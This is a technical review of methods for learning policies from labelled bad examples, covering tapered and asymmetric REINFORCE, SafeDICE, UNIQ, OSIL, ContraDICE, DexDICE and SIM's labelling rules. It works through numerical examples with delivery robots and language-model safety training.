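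Good recordings pull the other way. Let ρ be the total weight of the bad examples divided by that of the good ones. Huo and colleagues prove that, for ρ below 1, the policy of a continuous system settles at

good average + ρ/(1 − ρ) × (good average − bad average)

If a delivery robot's good runs average 4 km/h and its bad ones 6 km/h, a ρ of 0.25 gives a speed of 3.3 km/h, which may be a sensible correction. A ρ of 0.5 gives 2 km/h, and a ρ of 0.9 gives −14 km/h, which means the robot would drive backwards. When ρ is 1 or more, there is no stable speed.

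The same formula, applied to a language model's token probabilities, gives a negative value for any token that occurs only in the bad examples. No policy can assign a negative probability, so without an anchor, training has no finite stationary point even when ρ is small.

### Remedies

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* multiplies the push from each recorded failure by a capped probability ratio, called the taper, so that recorded failures push as strongly as failures sampled from the current model would on average. When the probability of the bad answer in the table has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01, the ratio is 0.1, which reduces the push from 0.099 to 0.0099. Good answers keep their full weight, so the model can still recover one that has become rare by accident.

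The paper tested this on Llama 3 8B with 16 recorded answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 32 to each problem in MATH. The approach almost doubled the model's Pass@1 on MATH. On GSM8K, training on the right answers alone ended with a substantially lower score. PPO was stable but made little progress, because it stops penalising an answer once that answer's probability has dropped by a fifth, and with recorded data most answers soon pass that point.

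With the cap, the model still improved in a harsher test that had 60% wrong answers and a much looser limit on the size of each update. Without the cap, the share of the model's solutions that were malformed rose from 12% before training to 31% at the end.

Bad examples also helped when the team selected training data. For each problem, they drew 64 answers, kept only the first right one, and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen wrong ones. Over several rounds on GSM8K, this method reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where right answers were scarce and each mattered more.

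Arnal and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler remedy, asymmetric REINFORCE, which sets the baseline a little below its usual value, the average reward. Suppose a quarter of the recorded answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. With the baseline at the average, 0.25, right answers have a weight of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the weights to 0.85 and −0.15.

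Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, interpret this as ordinary REINFORCE plus a regularising term. Adding 0.1 to every weight is the same as also cloning all the recorded answers with a weight of 0.1. A low baseline has the same anchoring effect, and Cao and colleagues interpret the same shift as pessimism.

Yao and colleagues also warn that subtracting the average reward as a baseline does not make it safe to train on recorded data. In an invented example of the problem, three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the recordings, so the average reward is 0.58. Each answer's score changes at a constant rate, equal to its share of the recordings times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The second answer's score rises fastest because that answer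 is common, so the model ends up always giving it and never the best one. Their two general remedies are to limit how far each update can move the model and to choose deliberately which recordings to train on. They find that clipping does far more to keep GRPO stable than the correction for old data does, and that a clipping range much wider than usual often speeds up learning without making it unstable.

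Huo and colleagues keep the penalty at full strength until an answer's surprisal, −log p, passes a threshold, then reduce it exponentially as the surprisal rises further. The taper in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* is a special case, with the threshold set at the answer's original probability. Under these tapers, the probability of a repeatedly penalised answer still falls towards zero, but as a power of the number of updates instead of exponentially.

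In a small artificial task with a continuous action, the team tested whether distant failures cause the collapse by removing the penalties either on bad actions close to the current policy or on distant ones. Removing the close ones left the collapse largely unchanged, while removing or capping the distant ones prevented it. In a similar task, increasing the weight of the bad examples first raised the reward above what good examples alone achieved, then made it collapse. The team had placed the best action beyond the good examples, on the side away from the bad ones, so this result shows that recorded failures can help, but not how often.

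In the language model test, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct trained on a fixed set of right and wrong solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target.

| Method | Pass@8 | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Preference Optimization | 8.5% | 66.2% |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | 14.4% | 99.5% |
| A variant of tapered REINFORCE | 14.4% | 99.1% |
| Huo and colleagues' taper | 15.7% | 99.4% |

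The last three are close together. In a separate comparison, based on the best result from a few settings and two random seeds, good-only training scored 14.0% and Huo and colleagues' taper again scored 15.7%. Adding the recorded failures, even with careful handling, therefore raised the score by less than two percentage points. The team's method had a similarly indecisive lead on robot tasks, totalling 698.8 points over nine standard locomotion data sets, against 698.5 for an older method whose score they took from the literature. The tapers mainly make recorded failures safe to use.

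### Right answers are not safe answers

All these experiments with language models count an answer as good if it is correct. In mathematics, a program can check this, and a model with a Pass@256 of 97% gets at least one right answer in 256 attempts for almost every problem. For safety, however, no program recognises every harmful answer, and the second most likely reply to a dangerous request may be dangerous too.

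In a safety version of the three-token example, a model responds to a request for a weapon recipe with one recipe 60% of the time, a different recipe 30% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. A reviewer has flagged only the first recipe. One step of bad-only training raises the second recipe from 30% to 38% and the refusal from 10% to 11%. Judged by the labels, the model improves steadily as training continues, because the flagged recipe becomes rarer. But by the time that recipe is down to 1%, the model gives the second one about 95% of the time and refuses about 4% of the time, less often than it did at the start.

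Some methods train for safety on bad examples alone. Cheng lists distributional dispreference optimisation, which learns only from answers that people rejected, and negative preference optimisation, which makes a model forget selected material by treating it only as bad examples. The second method was a response to the collapse that plain penalties cause. Cheng also cites a finding that unlearning harmful behaviour can match the safety of training on human preferences with 2% of the computation. Cheng's summaries are weak evidence of how well the methods work, because they are brief, the paper argues for training only on bad examples, and its reference list credits Zhu's paper to the wrong people.

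Pairing each bad example with a good one does not automatically solve the problem. Direct Preference Optimization increases the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out that this can happen while both answers become less likely, provided that the rejected one falls further. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Suppose a preferred refusal falls from 20% to 10% while a rejected recipe falls from 20% to 1%. The objective has improved because the refusal, once as likely as the recipe, is now ten times as likely. But the total probability of all other answers has risen from 60% to 89%, and the labels don't show whether those answers are safe.

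An operator can check for this danger before training by sampling a few hundred answers to risky requests, setting aside those the labels would catch, and reading the rest. If most of the rest are refusals or harmless answers, the model's prior is likely to shift probability from the penalized answers to acceptable ones. If many are harmful in ways the labels miss, penalties alone will make those more common, and the model needs good examples of what to do instead.

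## How can a safe policy be learned from recordings, without new trials?

If a policy stops crossing on red but starts doing something worse, offline training adds no new failures to the data that could correct it. The policy has to learn what to do instead from the recordings.

Unlabelled recordings usually supply the information about what else a robot can do at a junction and where each action leads. They serve the same purpose as the starting policy that anchored PMPO. *UNIQ* tested two versions trained on bad runs alone. One lowered the probability of the recorded actions, and the other maximised its distance from the bad behaviour. Both gave inconsistent results and failed to learn a correct policy, as one would expect if bad examples alone don't determine the best policy.

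### Subtracting the bad behaviour

SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the origin of this line of work. It treats the unlabelled recordings as a mixture of two kinds of behaviour:

dU = (1 − α) · dP + α · dN

Here dU is the visitation distribution of the unlabelled recordings, dP that of the preferred behaviour and dN that of the non-preferred behaviour, whose share α is unknown. The labelled bad runs show what dN looks like, so the preferred behaviour follows by subtraction:

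dP = (dU − α · dN) / (1 − α)

PMPO does the same with an anchor of strength β, where α corresponds to 1/β.

Suppose that in safe runs a delivery robot spends 70% of its steps on ordinary driving and 30% waiting at red lights. In bad runs it spends 70% on ordinary driving, 10% waiting and 20% crossing on red. If 40% of the recorded steps come from bad runs, the recordings as a whole contain 70% ordinary driving, 22% waiting and 8% crossing on red. The next table shows what the subtraction gives for different assumed shares of steps from bad runs.

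| Assumed share of bad behaviour | Ordinary driving | Waiting at red | Crossing on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain cloning) | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.34 | −0.04 |

Assuming too low a share leaves some of the bad behaviour in the result. If the assumed share is too high, the result contains a negative probability, and the logarithm in SafeDICE's objective is undefined. Ordinary driving stays at 70% whatever share is assumed, because it is equally common in safe and bad runs.

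The same error in the assumed share of bad behaviour does more harm when most of the recordings are bad, because the subtraction leaves only a small remainder and then scales it up. If the assumed share is 0.04 too low and half of the recorded behaviour is bad, the result is still about 7% bad. If 94% of the recorded behaviour is bad, the result is 40% bad.

Jang and colleagues avoid guessing the share by setting α to the smallest value of dU/dN over all state-action pairs, which is the largest share that leaves no probability negative. In the example the three ratios are 1, 2.2 and 0.4, so the rule gives 0.40, which is correct because the safe runs never cross on red. If such crossings also made up 2% of the steps in safe runs, the rule would give 0.46 and remove those crossings too, which errs on the side of safety.

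They also derive an upper limit of ε/(1+ε) on this error, where ε is an upper bound on the smallest ratio of dP to dN. The proof contains a sign mistake, and the correct limit is ε. This changes little, since both limits are close to zero when at least one kind of bad step is almost absent from the safe runs.

A practical weakness is that a classifier has to estimate the ratios, and the rule uses the most extreme estimate in the whole data set. If the classifier wrongly gave a single unlabelled step a 95% chance of coming from the bad set, the estimated share would drop to 1/0.95 − 1, or about 0.05, and SafeDICE would do little more than clone the recordings.

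The subtraction may give a distribution that no policy can produce, so SafeDICE looks for the closest one that obeys the dynamics, meaning that visits into each state match visits out of it. It then clones the unlabelled recordings, giving more weight to the steps that should become more common. If we ignore the dynamics, the weights in the example are 1 for ordinary driving, 0.30/0.22 = 1.36 for waiting and 0 for crossing on red.

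### How much safer SafeDICE was

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and two Safety Gym tasks with the point robot. For each task, they mixed runs from a policy that ignored the cost with runs from a policy that avoided it. Returns in the table are normalised, and the last column gives the average cost of the safe runs hidden in the mixture.

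| Task | Labelled bad runs | Unlabelled runs | Cloning: return | Cloning: cost | SafeDICE: return | SafeDICE: cost | Safe runs: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 80 | 5,000 | 100 | 184 | 100 | 155 | 72 |
| Walker | 10 | 2,000 | 98 | 152 | 100 | 69 | 56 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 2,000 | 100 | 178 | 100 | 148 | 97 |
| Point goal | 50 | 2,000 | 94 | 51 | 92 | 39 | 14 |
| Point button | 50 | 2,000 | 89 | 98 | 71 | 71 | 12 |

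SafeDICE did best on the walker task. With ten labelled runs, it closed 87% of the gap between the cost of a policy cloned from all the runs and the cost of the safe runs, and the share of runs that broke the constraint fell from 22% to zero. On the other four tasks it closed only 26% to 37% of the gap. On cartpole, a third of its runs still broke the constraint, and the worst tenth of its runs had a slightly higher cost than the clone's worst tenth. Jang and colleagues explain that some starting positions of the cart make a violation unavoidable.

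The safe and unsafe policies earned almost the same return on every task except point button, so copying the safe policy gave up almost no return. On point button, the safe policy earned 8.3 and the unsafe one 21.9, and SafeDICE's return fell along with its cost.

SafeDICE compares more favourably with other methods. Two of the rivals have a setting that controls how strongly they use the bad examples, and Jang and colleagues gave each the best of eight values, which a real operator could not find without new trials. On all five tasks, SafeDICE had the lowest average cost of the methods with the same labels. On three of them, it also had a lower cost than COptiDICE, an offline method that received the true reward and cost of every step.

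Jang and colleagues then varied the data on the walker task. They used between 5 and 50 labelled runs, and SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew as that number fell. SafeDICE also stayed ahead when they varied the share of safe runs in the unlabelled data from 20% to 80%. They conclude that the method works regardless of the mixture, but they tested no mixture with less than 20% safe runs.

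### Moving away from the bad behaviour

The subtraction gives the policy something to copy, but *UNIQ* argues that what remains may not be worth copying. If the unlabelled recordings are mostly poor, the remainder will be mostly poor too.

UNIQ instead maximises the distance from the bad behaviour, by searching for a reward r and a policy together:

minimise over r and π: (average r in the bad runs) − (average r in the policy's runs) − (entropy of π) + ψ(r)

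The best reward is low on bad runs and high elsewhere, and the best policy collects as much of it as possible. The entropy term keeps the policy's actions varied. The regulariser ψ penalises extreme rewards; without it, the gap between low and high rewards could grow without limit. (The paper prints the regulariser as t − t², but minimising that would favour extreme rewards, so the square needs the opposite sign.) As in SIM, the reward and the policy are optimised towards the same objective.

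UNIQ uses the unlabelled recordings twice. A handful of bad runs gives only a rough average, so UNIQ estimates that average from the unlabelled runs, weighting each step by how much more common it is in the bad runs than in the unlabelled ones. It then learns the final policy by cloning the unlabelled actions, with larger weights on those that lead to high reward. Cloning restricts the policy to actions that appear in the recordings.

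The main test used four Safety Gym tasks. The unlabelled data always contained 1,600 runs from a policy trained without a cost limit, plus 1,600, 400 or 100 runs from a safe policy trained with SIM. These are the results for the point robot, with a cost limit of 25. (The paper's main text lists the three amounts of safe data in the reverse order, but its appendix and its results fit the order used here.)

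| Task | Safe runs | Cloning: return | Cloning: cost | SafeDICE: return | SafeDICE: cost | UNIQ: return | UNIQ: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point goal | 1,600 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 26.6 | 36.3 | 20.7 | 23.5 |
| Point goal | 400 | 27.1 | 48.8 | 27.0 | 46.8 | 23.4 | 27.1 |
| Point goal | 100 | 27.1 | 51.0 | 27.1 | 50.7 | 26.4 | 40.6 |
| Point button | 1,600 | 25.9 | 92.9 | 23.0 | 66.5 | 8.8 | 12.2 |
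| Point button | 400 | 29.2 | 118.7 | 28.8 | 114.6 | 10.3 | 19.1 |
| Point button | 100 | 30.6 | 130.9 | 30.3 | 128.6 | 14.9 | 55.5 |

UNIQ had the lowest average cost in all twelve comparisons, including those on the car robot's tasks, and met the cost limit in five. SafeDICE never met it. With only 100 safe runs, about 6% of the unlabelled data, SafeDICE was hardly safer than plain cloning, as expected when the safe remainder is so small. This doesn't contradict Jang and colleagues' results, because their lowest share of safe runs was more than three times as high, and they used a different task.

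UNIQ paid for its safety with return. A clone of the safe runs alone, which an operator without good labels could not train, earned 25.9 on point goal at a cost of 26.0, and 16.4 on point button at a cost of 29.1. With 1,600 safe runs, UNIQ earned 20.7 and 8.8. The paper explains the low return on the button tasks by saying that avoiding the bad actions leaves no high-return options. That can't be the whole story, because the safe policy found a better option on point button at a moderate cost, and on point goal safe behaviour earned nearly as much as unsafe behaviour. A likelier reason is that UNIQ also moves away from harmless things that bad runs happen to contain. The paper itself names this as a limitation, noting that an undesirable run may include good actions. (Finding out which steps were at fault is a separate problem, and SafeMIL is one attempt at it.)

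A policy can also have a low average cost but still do badly in its worst runs. On point goal with 1,600 safe runs, UNIQ's average cost was much lower than SafeDICE's, but the worst tenth of UNIQ's runs had a cost of about 101, compared with 95 for SafeDICE.

### Does the quality of the unlabelled data matter?

The quality of the unlabelled data affected UNIQ's results in the table, although according to *UNIQ* it should not in theory, because the estimated weights correct for it. As the number of safe runs fell from 1,600 to 100, UNIQ's cost rose from 23.5 to 40.6 on point goal and from 12.2 to 55.5 on point button.

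The last step of the method probably explains this. The correction applies to the reward, but the final cloning step draws its actions from the uncorrected recordings, so an action's probability depends on both its weight and how often it occurs. Suppose that at a red light UNIQ gives waiting three times the weight of crossing. If the recordings contain equal numbers of each, the clone crosses 25% of the time. If 90% of the recorded actions are crossings, the clone crosses 75% of the time with the same weights.

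The team varied the number of runs labelled bad from 25 to 500, with 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe runs in the unlabelled data. The cost tended to fall for every method as the bad set grew, and UNIQ improved the most. With enough bad runs, its cost was even lower than that of the clone trained only on safe runs, which had no information about what to avoid.

On two further tasks, in which simulated animals must run without exceeding a speed limit, one bad run was enough. The cost limit was again 25.

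| Task, with one labelled bad run | SafeDICE: return | SafeDICE: cost | UNIQ: return | UNIQ: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 2,910 | 576 | 2,755 | 0 |
| Ant | 2,724 | 507 | 2,841 | 17 |

These tasks suit the method unusually well. In an unsafe run, the agent moves too fast nearly the whole way and accumulates a cost of more than 600, so one run shows the fault hundreds of times. By contrast, a delivery robot's bad run may contain thousands of safe steps and only one fault, such as running a red light.

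### Learning a cost from the bad runs

OSIL, from Burnwal and colleagues, returns to the constrained problem that an operator would solve if the reward and cost were known, and estimates the missing parts. It has three stages:

1. Train a model that gives each step a cost between 0 and 1, so that the summed cost of a bad run exceeds that of an unlabelled run.
2. Use those costs to estimate how much cost will follow from each action in each state.
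3. Clone the unlabelled recordings as closely as possible, subject to a limit on that expected cost.

Stage 3 replaces the unknown reward with closeness to the recordings. Burnwal and colleagues justify this with a lower bound. The new policy's return is at least that of the recorded policy minus

(2ε / (1 − γ)) · √(largest KL divergence in any state)

where ε is the most that any one action changes the expected return. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a largest divergence of 0.01, it allows a loss of 20 points. It also says nothing useful if the recorded return was poor to begin with, which is why OSIL has to assume that it was high. In training, the average divergence over the recorded states takes the place of the largest one, so the bound no longer strictly applies.

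The cost model in stage 1 learns from comparisons that always rank a bad run as costlier than an unlabelled one, an assumption Jang and colleagues had objected to. Burnwal and colleagues admit that the assumption is sometimes false, but they found no loss of performance in their experiments. They suggest this is because unlabelled runs cost less on average.

A short calculation supports them. Suppose there are only safe runs and identical bad runs, and let Δ be the learned cost of a bad run minus that of a safe run. When a labelled bad run is compared with an unlabelled run that is also bad, the two costs are equal, so the comparison only adds a constant to the training loss. Only comparisons with safe runs depend on Δ, and they all push it up. Violations hidden among the unlabelled runs therefore weaken the signal but don't reverse it. Real runs are never identical, though, and a flexible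 model could separate the labelled violations from the hidden ones by an irrelevant detail, such as which camera recorded them.

A second difficulty is setting the limit for OSIL. The learned cost has no natural unit, so an operator who will accept one red-light violation in ten runs can't translate that into a limit.

Burnwal and colleagues' main objection to SafeDICE is that real runs don't fall into two types. That is true, but the objection is weaker than it looks because SafeDICE subtracts steps rather than whole runs. Suppose a third of the delivery robot's recordings are safe runs, a third are bad runs, and a third are intermediate runs in which 4% of the steps are red-light crossings, 26% are waiting and 70% are ordinary driving. Across all the recordings, 8% of the steps are crossings, 22% are waiting and 70% are ordinary driving, which is exactly the mixture in the earlier example.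 The subtraction therefore gives the same answer, with no crossings left. Intermediate runs do no harm if they contain the same violations as the bad runs, only fewer. The subtraction fails when they contain different violations, such as stopping half a metre past the line.

Burnwal and colleagues report that, on navigation tasks and tasks with speed limits, OSIL kept a high return and was nearly 2.8 times safer than the best earlier method. That figure is an average over all the tasks and five random seeds, so a few tasks on which the other methods did very badly could account for much of it.

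### Adding a small good set

ContraDICE, the method from Hoang and colleagues (2025) that adds a small good set to the bad one, minimises

KL(d‖dG) − α · KL(d‖dB)

where dG and dB describe good and bad behaviour, and α is now the strength of the push away from the bad. Subtracting a divergence usually makes an objective hard to minimise, because training can get stuck in a false minimum. Writing out the logarithms shows why that doesn't happen here as long as α is at most 1:

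(1 − α) · Σ d log d − Σ d log dG + α · Σ d log dB

The last two sums are linear in d, and the first is convex, so the whole objective is convex if 1 − α is not negative. When α is above 1, the first term changes sign and the objective favours extreme solutions.

If we ignore the dynamics and require only that d sums to one, setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − α) log d = log dG − α log dB + constant, and so

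d ∝ (dG / dB^α)^(1/(1 − α))

Suppose three actions make up 50%, 40% and 10% of good behaviour, and 60%, 10% and 30% of bad behaviour.

| α | Common in both | Mostly good | Mostly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (good-only) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The mostly bad action becomes rarer, as intended. But the action that is common in both sets falls from half of all behaviour to a fifth at α = 0.5, and almost disappears at 0.75, even if it is harmless, like driving along an empty pavement. The formula uses only how common an action is in each set, not whether it caused the harm. SafeDICE's subtraction doesn't have this side effect. In the earlier delivery robot example, it leaves ordinary driving at 70%, while ContraDICE at α = 0.5 would cut it to 44%.

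In practice, the dynamics reduce this distortion. A robot has to drive to reach a red light, so no policy could produce a distribution with hardly any driving. The distortion remains where the robot has a choice, for example between a busy main road and a quiet detour.

When the bad set is small, chance variation in it can also have a large effect on the learned policy. If the mostly good action made up 1% of bad behaviour instead of 10%, with the difference going to the common action, its share of the learned behaviour at α = 0.5 would rise from 78% to 98%. If the bad set didn't contain it at all, the objective, though convex, would have no lower limit, because KL(d‖dB) would be infinite. Hoang and colleagues make training more stable by replacing an exponential in their objective with a straight line that lies below it, but they still weight each recorded step using the same ratio, so a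 chance gap in a small bad set can still have a large effect.

At α = 0 the table reproduces the good behaviour, which would be the right answer if the good set were large. The push is useful only because the good set is small. To compensate for the small good set, ContraDICE estimates the ratios from the good and bad sets, then uses them to weight the examples it clones from the large unlabelled set. Hoang and colleagues report that it consistently beat earlier methods on standard offline benchmarks, both with and without a bad set.

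### Separate experts for safety and performance

Good examples for these methods have to be both safe and effective, and such runs can be rare. A cautious driver obeys every rule and arrives late, while a courier arrives early and runs red lights. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, collect the two kinds of run separately. The safe runs determine which steps the policy may take, and the high-performing runs determine how often it takes each of them:

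minimise KL(d‖d_fast) subject to: d contains only steps that occur in the safe runs

If we again ignore the dynamics, the solution is the fast behaviour with every step outside the safe runs removed and the probabilities of the remaining steps rescaled. This is the filtered distribution, with the safe runs as the filter.

Suppose the courier spends 60% of the steps at full speed, 10% crawling and 30% crossing on red, while the cautious driver spends 20% at full speed and 80% crawling. DexDICE's rule gives 86% at full speed and 14% crawling. Minimising the sum of the divergences from both experts would give 55% and 45%, so the robot would copy much of the cautious driver's slowness. This is Seo and colleagues' main argument against older methods, which try to imitate the safe runs.

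They prove that a policy meeting the constraint exactly never visits an unsafe region, with high probability, but the guarantee covers only this ideal solution. In practice, a classifier decides which steps count as safe by comparing how often they appear in the safe runs and in the unlabelled ones. Its derivation assumes, as SafeDICE does, that the unlabelled data is a mixture of the safe expert's behaviour and unsafe behaviour. A step the cautious driver takes only occasionally, such as driving at full speed on an empty pavement, could look unsafe because the courier takes it so often.

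Seo and colleagues tested DexDICE on re-sorted recordings from DSRL, an existing benchmark, and on a real mobile robot that learned to navigate from runs steered by people. They report that it clearly outperformed the other methods on the real robot and still performed well with less data or lower-quality data.

### Dangers that the bad set does not contain

Methods that use only bad labels do not protect against a danger that nobody labelled. Suppose a robot behaves safely in 60% of its recorded runs, crosses on red in 20% and uses the cycle lane in 20%, and these three kinds of run have no steps in common. If the labelled bad runs show only red-light crossings, SafeDICE sets α to 0.2 and removes all the red-light runs. Cycle-lane runs then make up 25% of what remains, up from 20%.

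Partial coverage may not help either. If four fifths of the labelled runs cross on red and one fifth use the cycle lane, the rule gives α = 0.25. The crossings disappear, but the cycle-lane runs stay at 20%. Jang and colleagues report a better result in a small grid world. The labelled and unlabelled data contained two bad routes in different proportions, and SafeDICE avoided both. They show this only in a picture of the learned policy, and the calculation above suggests that it won't hold in general.

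UNIQ and OSIL can both favour dangerous behaviour that is absent from the bad set. UNIQ gives high rewards to steps that are rare in the bad set, so if that set shows only red-light crossings, it can reward driving in a cycle lane as well as safe driving. OSIL trains its cost model to score unlabelled runs lower than bad ones, so steps that occur only in unlabelled runs get a low learned cost. More labels of the same kind would not help in either case, because recordings of red-light crossings contain no information about cycle lanes.

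Examples labelled good offer some protection against harmful steps that nobody has labelled bad. ContraDICE's formula gives a probability of zero to any step that never occurs in good behaviour, and DexDICE excludes every step that is missing from the safe runs. Both methods also exclude harmless behaviour that nobody recorded, so a robot whose safe runs all took place in daylight would have no permitted steps at night.

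## How does the line between good and bad shape the result?

Someone has to decide which runs count as bad before any of these methods can start. In the SIM paper, Hoang and colleagues use five labelling rules, each of which gives the filtered policy a different guarantee.

### Five labelling rules

In the table, "average" means the starting policy's average. Every row assumes that some policy can produce the filtered distribution.

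| A run is bad if | Where the rule appears | Return after filtering | Cost after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its return is no higher than average and its cost is over the limit | Proposition 1, for a feasible starting policy | No lower | No higher, and within the limit |
| Its return is no higher than average and its cost is above average | Proposition 3 | No lower | No higher, but possibly over the limit |
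| Its cost is over the limit | Proposition 3 | Can fall | No higher, and within the limit |
| An outside judge says that it broke the limit | Proposition 3 | Can fall | No higher, and within the limit, if the judge is always right |
| Its return is below a threshold or its cost is over the limit | SIM | At least the threshold | Within the limit, but can rise |

The first two rules protect both return and safety because they delete a run only if it does badly on both. However, they keep violations that earn high returns. Suppose the delivery robot crosses on red in half of its runs, with a return of 9 and a cost of 2, and waits in the other half, with a return of 6 and a cost of 0. The cost limit is 1. The starting policy has an expected return of 7.5 and an expected cost of 1, so it is feasible. Neither rule deletes anything, because the violations have above-average returns. A rule based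 on cost alone deletes the violations, which cuts the expected cost to 0 and the expected return to 6.

The safety guarantee for the cost-only rule has a two-line proof:

- Every remaining run costs at most κ, so the average cost of the remaining runs is at most κ.
- Every deleted run costs more than every remaining run, so deleting them cannot raise the average cost.

Hoang and colleagues state this result for a starting policy that is not feasible, but the proof works for any starting policy that sometimes stays within the limit.

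The first rule needs a starting policy that meets the cost limit. Suppose the cost limit is 2 and two kinds of run are equally common, one with a return of 1 and a cost of 3, the other with a return of 9 and a cost of 7. Return and cost both average 5. The first rule deletes only the lower-cost kind, so the expected cost rises from 5 to 7. The second rule deletes nothing, so the policy stays over the limit. The cost-only rule deletes every run, leaving none to copy.

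When a judge replaces the cost function, Proposition 3 assumes that the judge identifies exactly the runs over the limit, so the guarantee is the same as for the cost-only rule.

Under SIM's rule, the return can fall only if the threshold is below the starting policy's average. In the red-light example, a threshold of 5 deletes the same runs as the cost-only rule and lowers the return to 6. A threshold of 7.5 would protect the return, but no run in the example both passes it and stays within the cost limit.

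SIM's rule can also make a policy less safe without breaking the cost limit. Suppose half of the runs never leave the depot (return 0, cost 0) and the rest make a delivery (return 10, cost 1). A return threshold of 5 removes the depot runs, so the expected cost doubles from 0.5 to 1, which is still allowed if the limit is 1.

### How SIM sets its thresholds

SIM has separate return thresholds for good and bad runs. By default, the good threshold is fixed at the starting policy's expected return. For the car button task, Hoang and colleagues set it to 15 when the starting policy averaged 14.4, and to 7 when a less trained one averaged 5.3.

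In each round, SIM sets the bad threshold one standard deviation below the average return of the latest batch, up to a maximum. In Safety Gym the maximum is half the good threshold or the good threshold minus 5, whichever is larger. If the good threshold is 15, the maximum is 10. A batch that averages 14 with a standard deviation of 3 would put the bad threshold at 11, so SIM uses 10 instead. Among the runs within the cost limit, those that return at least 15 are then good, those that return less than 10 are bad, and the rest get no label.

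The maximum matters once the policy improves. If a later batch averages 20 with a standard deviation of 2, the formula alone would set the bad threshold at 18, and a run that returned 16 would be labelled both good and bad.

A fixed threshold for good trajectories stops pushing the policy to improve once most trajectories pass it, and it gives a weak policy nothing to imitate. The second problem probably explains why one training run in six failed on the point push task. Hoang and colleagues rescued that run by setting the good threshold in each round to the batch's average return plus two standard deviations. A failing policy can reach this threshold much more easily than the fixed one, even though only about one trajectory in 44 would pass if returns followed a bell curve. For example, if the returns average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the moving threshold is 3, and it rises as the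 policy improves.

The evidence for the moving threshold is a single failed run on one task. The moving threshold also leaves very few good examples per round. If each batch has 50 runs of 1,000 steps, which would fit the buffer size in the paper's settings, only about one run per batch would pass the threshold, and that run must also meet the cost limit.

### Learning from a judge's verdicts

Hoang and colleagues tested SIM on the point goal and car push tasks without access to the cost function. The algorithm received only a judge's label of whether each run had exceeded the cost limit. The starting policy came from ordinary PPO, which ignores safety, so this was the infeasible start that Proposition 3 describes. SIM learned policies that stayed within the limit and achieved returns competitive with those of PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the costs.

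In this experiment, a program judged each run by comparing its true cost with the limit, so it never made a mistake. The result shows that SIM can manage with one bit of safety information per run, at least on these two tasks. It doesn't show how SIM would perform with a reviewer who sometimes misjudges a run. In a later comparison by Chirra and colleagues, SIM exceeded the limit on most of eleven tasks when it had only safety labels, which suggests that the good result depends on the task.

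### How selective should the labels be?

Hoang and colleagues write that stricter labels tend to give better policies as long as some policy can avoid all the bad runs. They still advise against being too selective, because selecting well is hard in practice.

The first half of this advice follows from the filtered distribution. In the six-state example, keeping only the best run would raise the expected return to 5, compared with 3.6 from deleting the bad run, but it would also raise the expected cost from 1.83 to 2.

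Stricter labels leave fewer good examples to learn from. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) analyses two related methods. One clones only the runs with the highest returns. The other trains a policy on all the runs, with each run's return as an extra input, and then sets that input to a high value when the policy is used. The first method learns nothing from the runs it discards, so cloning the top 1% of 1,000 runs means learning from only ten.

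Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct an environment in which the number of runs needed grows exponentially with run length, even though the policy's choices are the only source of randomness. The first action decides which region the robot enters. The better region offers twice as much reward per step, but the starting policy rarely collects it. The starting policy gets a return of exactly 3 with probability 1/1,000 after the better first action and 1/64 after the worse one. If it chooses both actions equally often, 94% of the runs with that return began with the worse action, and a clone of those runs will begin that way too. Only a return that the worse region cannot provide would identify the better action. For runs of 12 steps, it takes on the order of a million runs to see one such return.

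The effect of strictness therefore depends on the amount of data. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, found the same pattern in a different setting. Most of the methods they studied count every run as a success at something. Counting some outcomes as failures hurt performance when data were scarce and helped when data were plentiful.

### Strict labels can reward luck

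More data won't help if the good runs were just lucky. Suppose the delivery robot can take a fast route, with a return of 10 and an accident in 10% of runs, or a slow route, with a return of 5 and no accidents. The starting policy takes each route half the time, so 5% of its runs have an accident.

The operator labels a run good if its return is at least 8 and it has no accident. Only accident-free runs on the fast route qualify. A policy cloned from these runs always takes the fast route, and its accident rate is 10%, twice the original rate. As with the random layouts in Safety Gym, no policy can match the filtered distribution, which contains no accidents.

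Lowering the threshold to 4 adds the slow runs to the good set. Good runs on the fast route then make up 45% of all runs, and good runs on the slow route make up 50%. The clone takes the fast route with probability 0.45/0.95, or 47%, and its accident rate is 4.7%, a small improvement. The return falls from 7.5 to 7.4.

Further rounds help here because each new batch contains new accidents to delete, which wouldn't happen in a world without chance. Each round multiplies the odds of taking the fast route by 0.9. After 21 rounds, the robot takes that route less than 10% of the time, and fewer than 1% of its runs have an accident. This agrees with Brun and Sun's convergence result if we count a run without an accident as a reward of 1.

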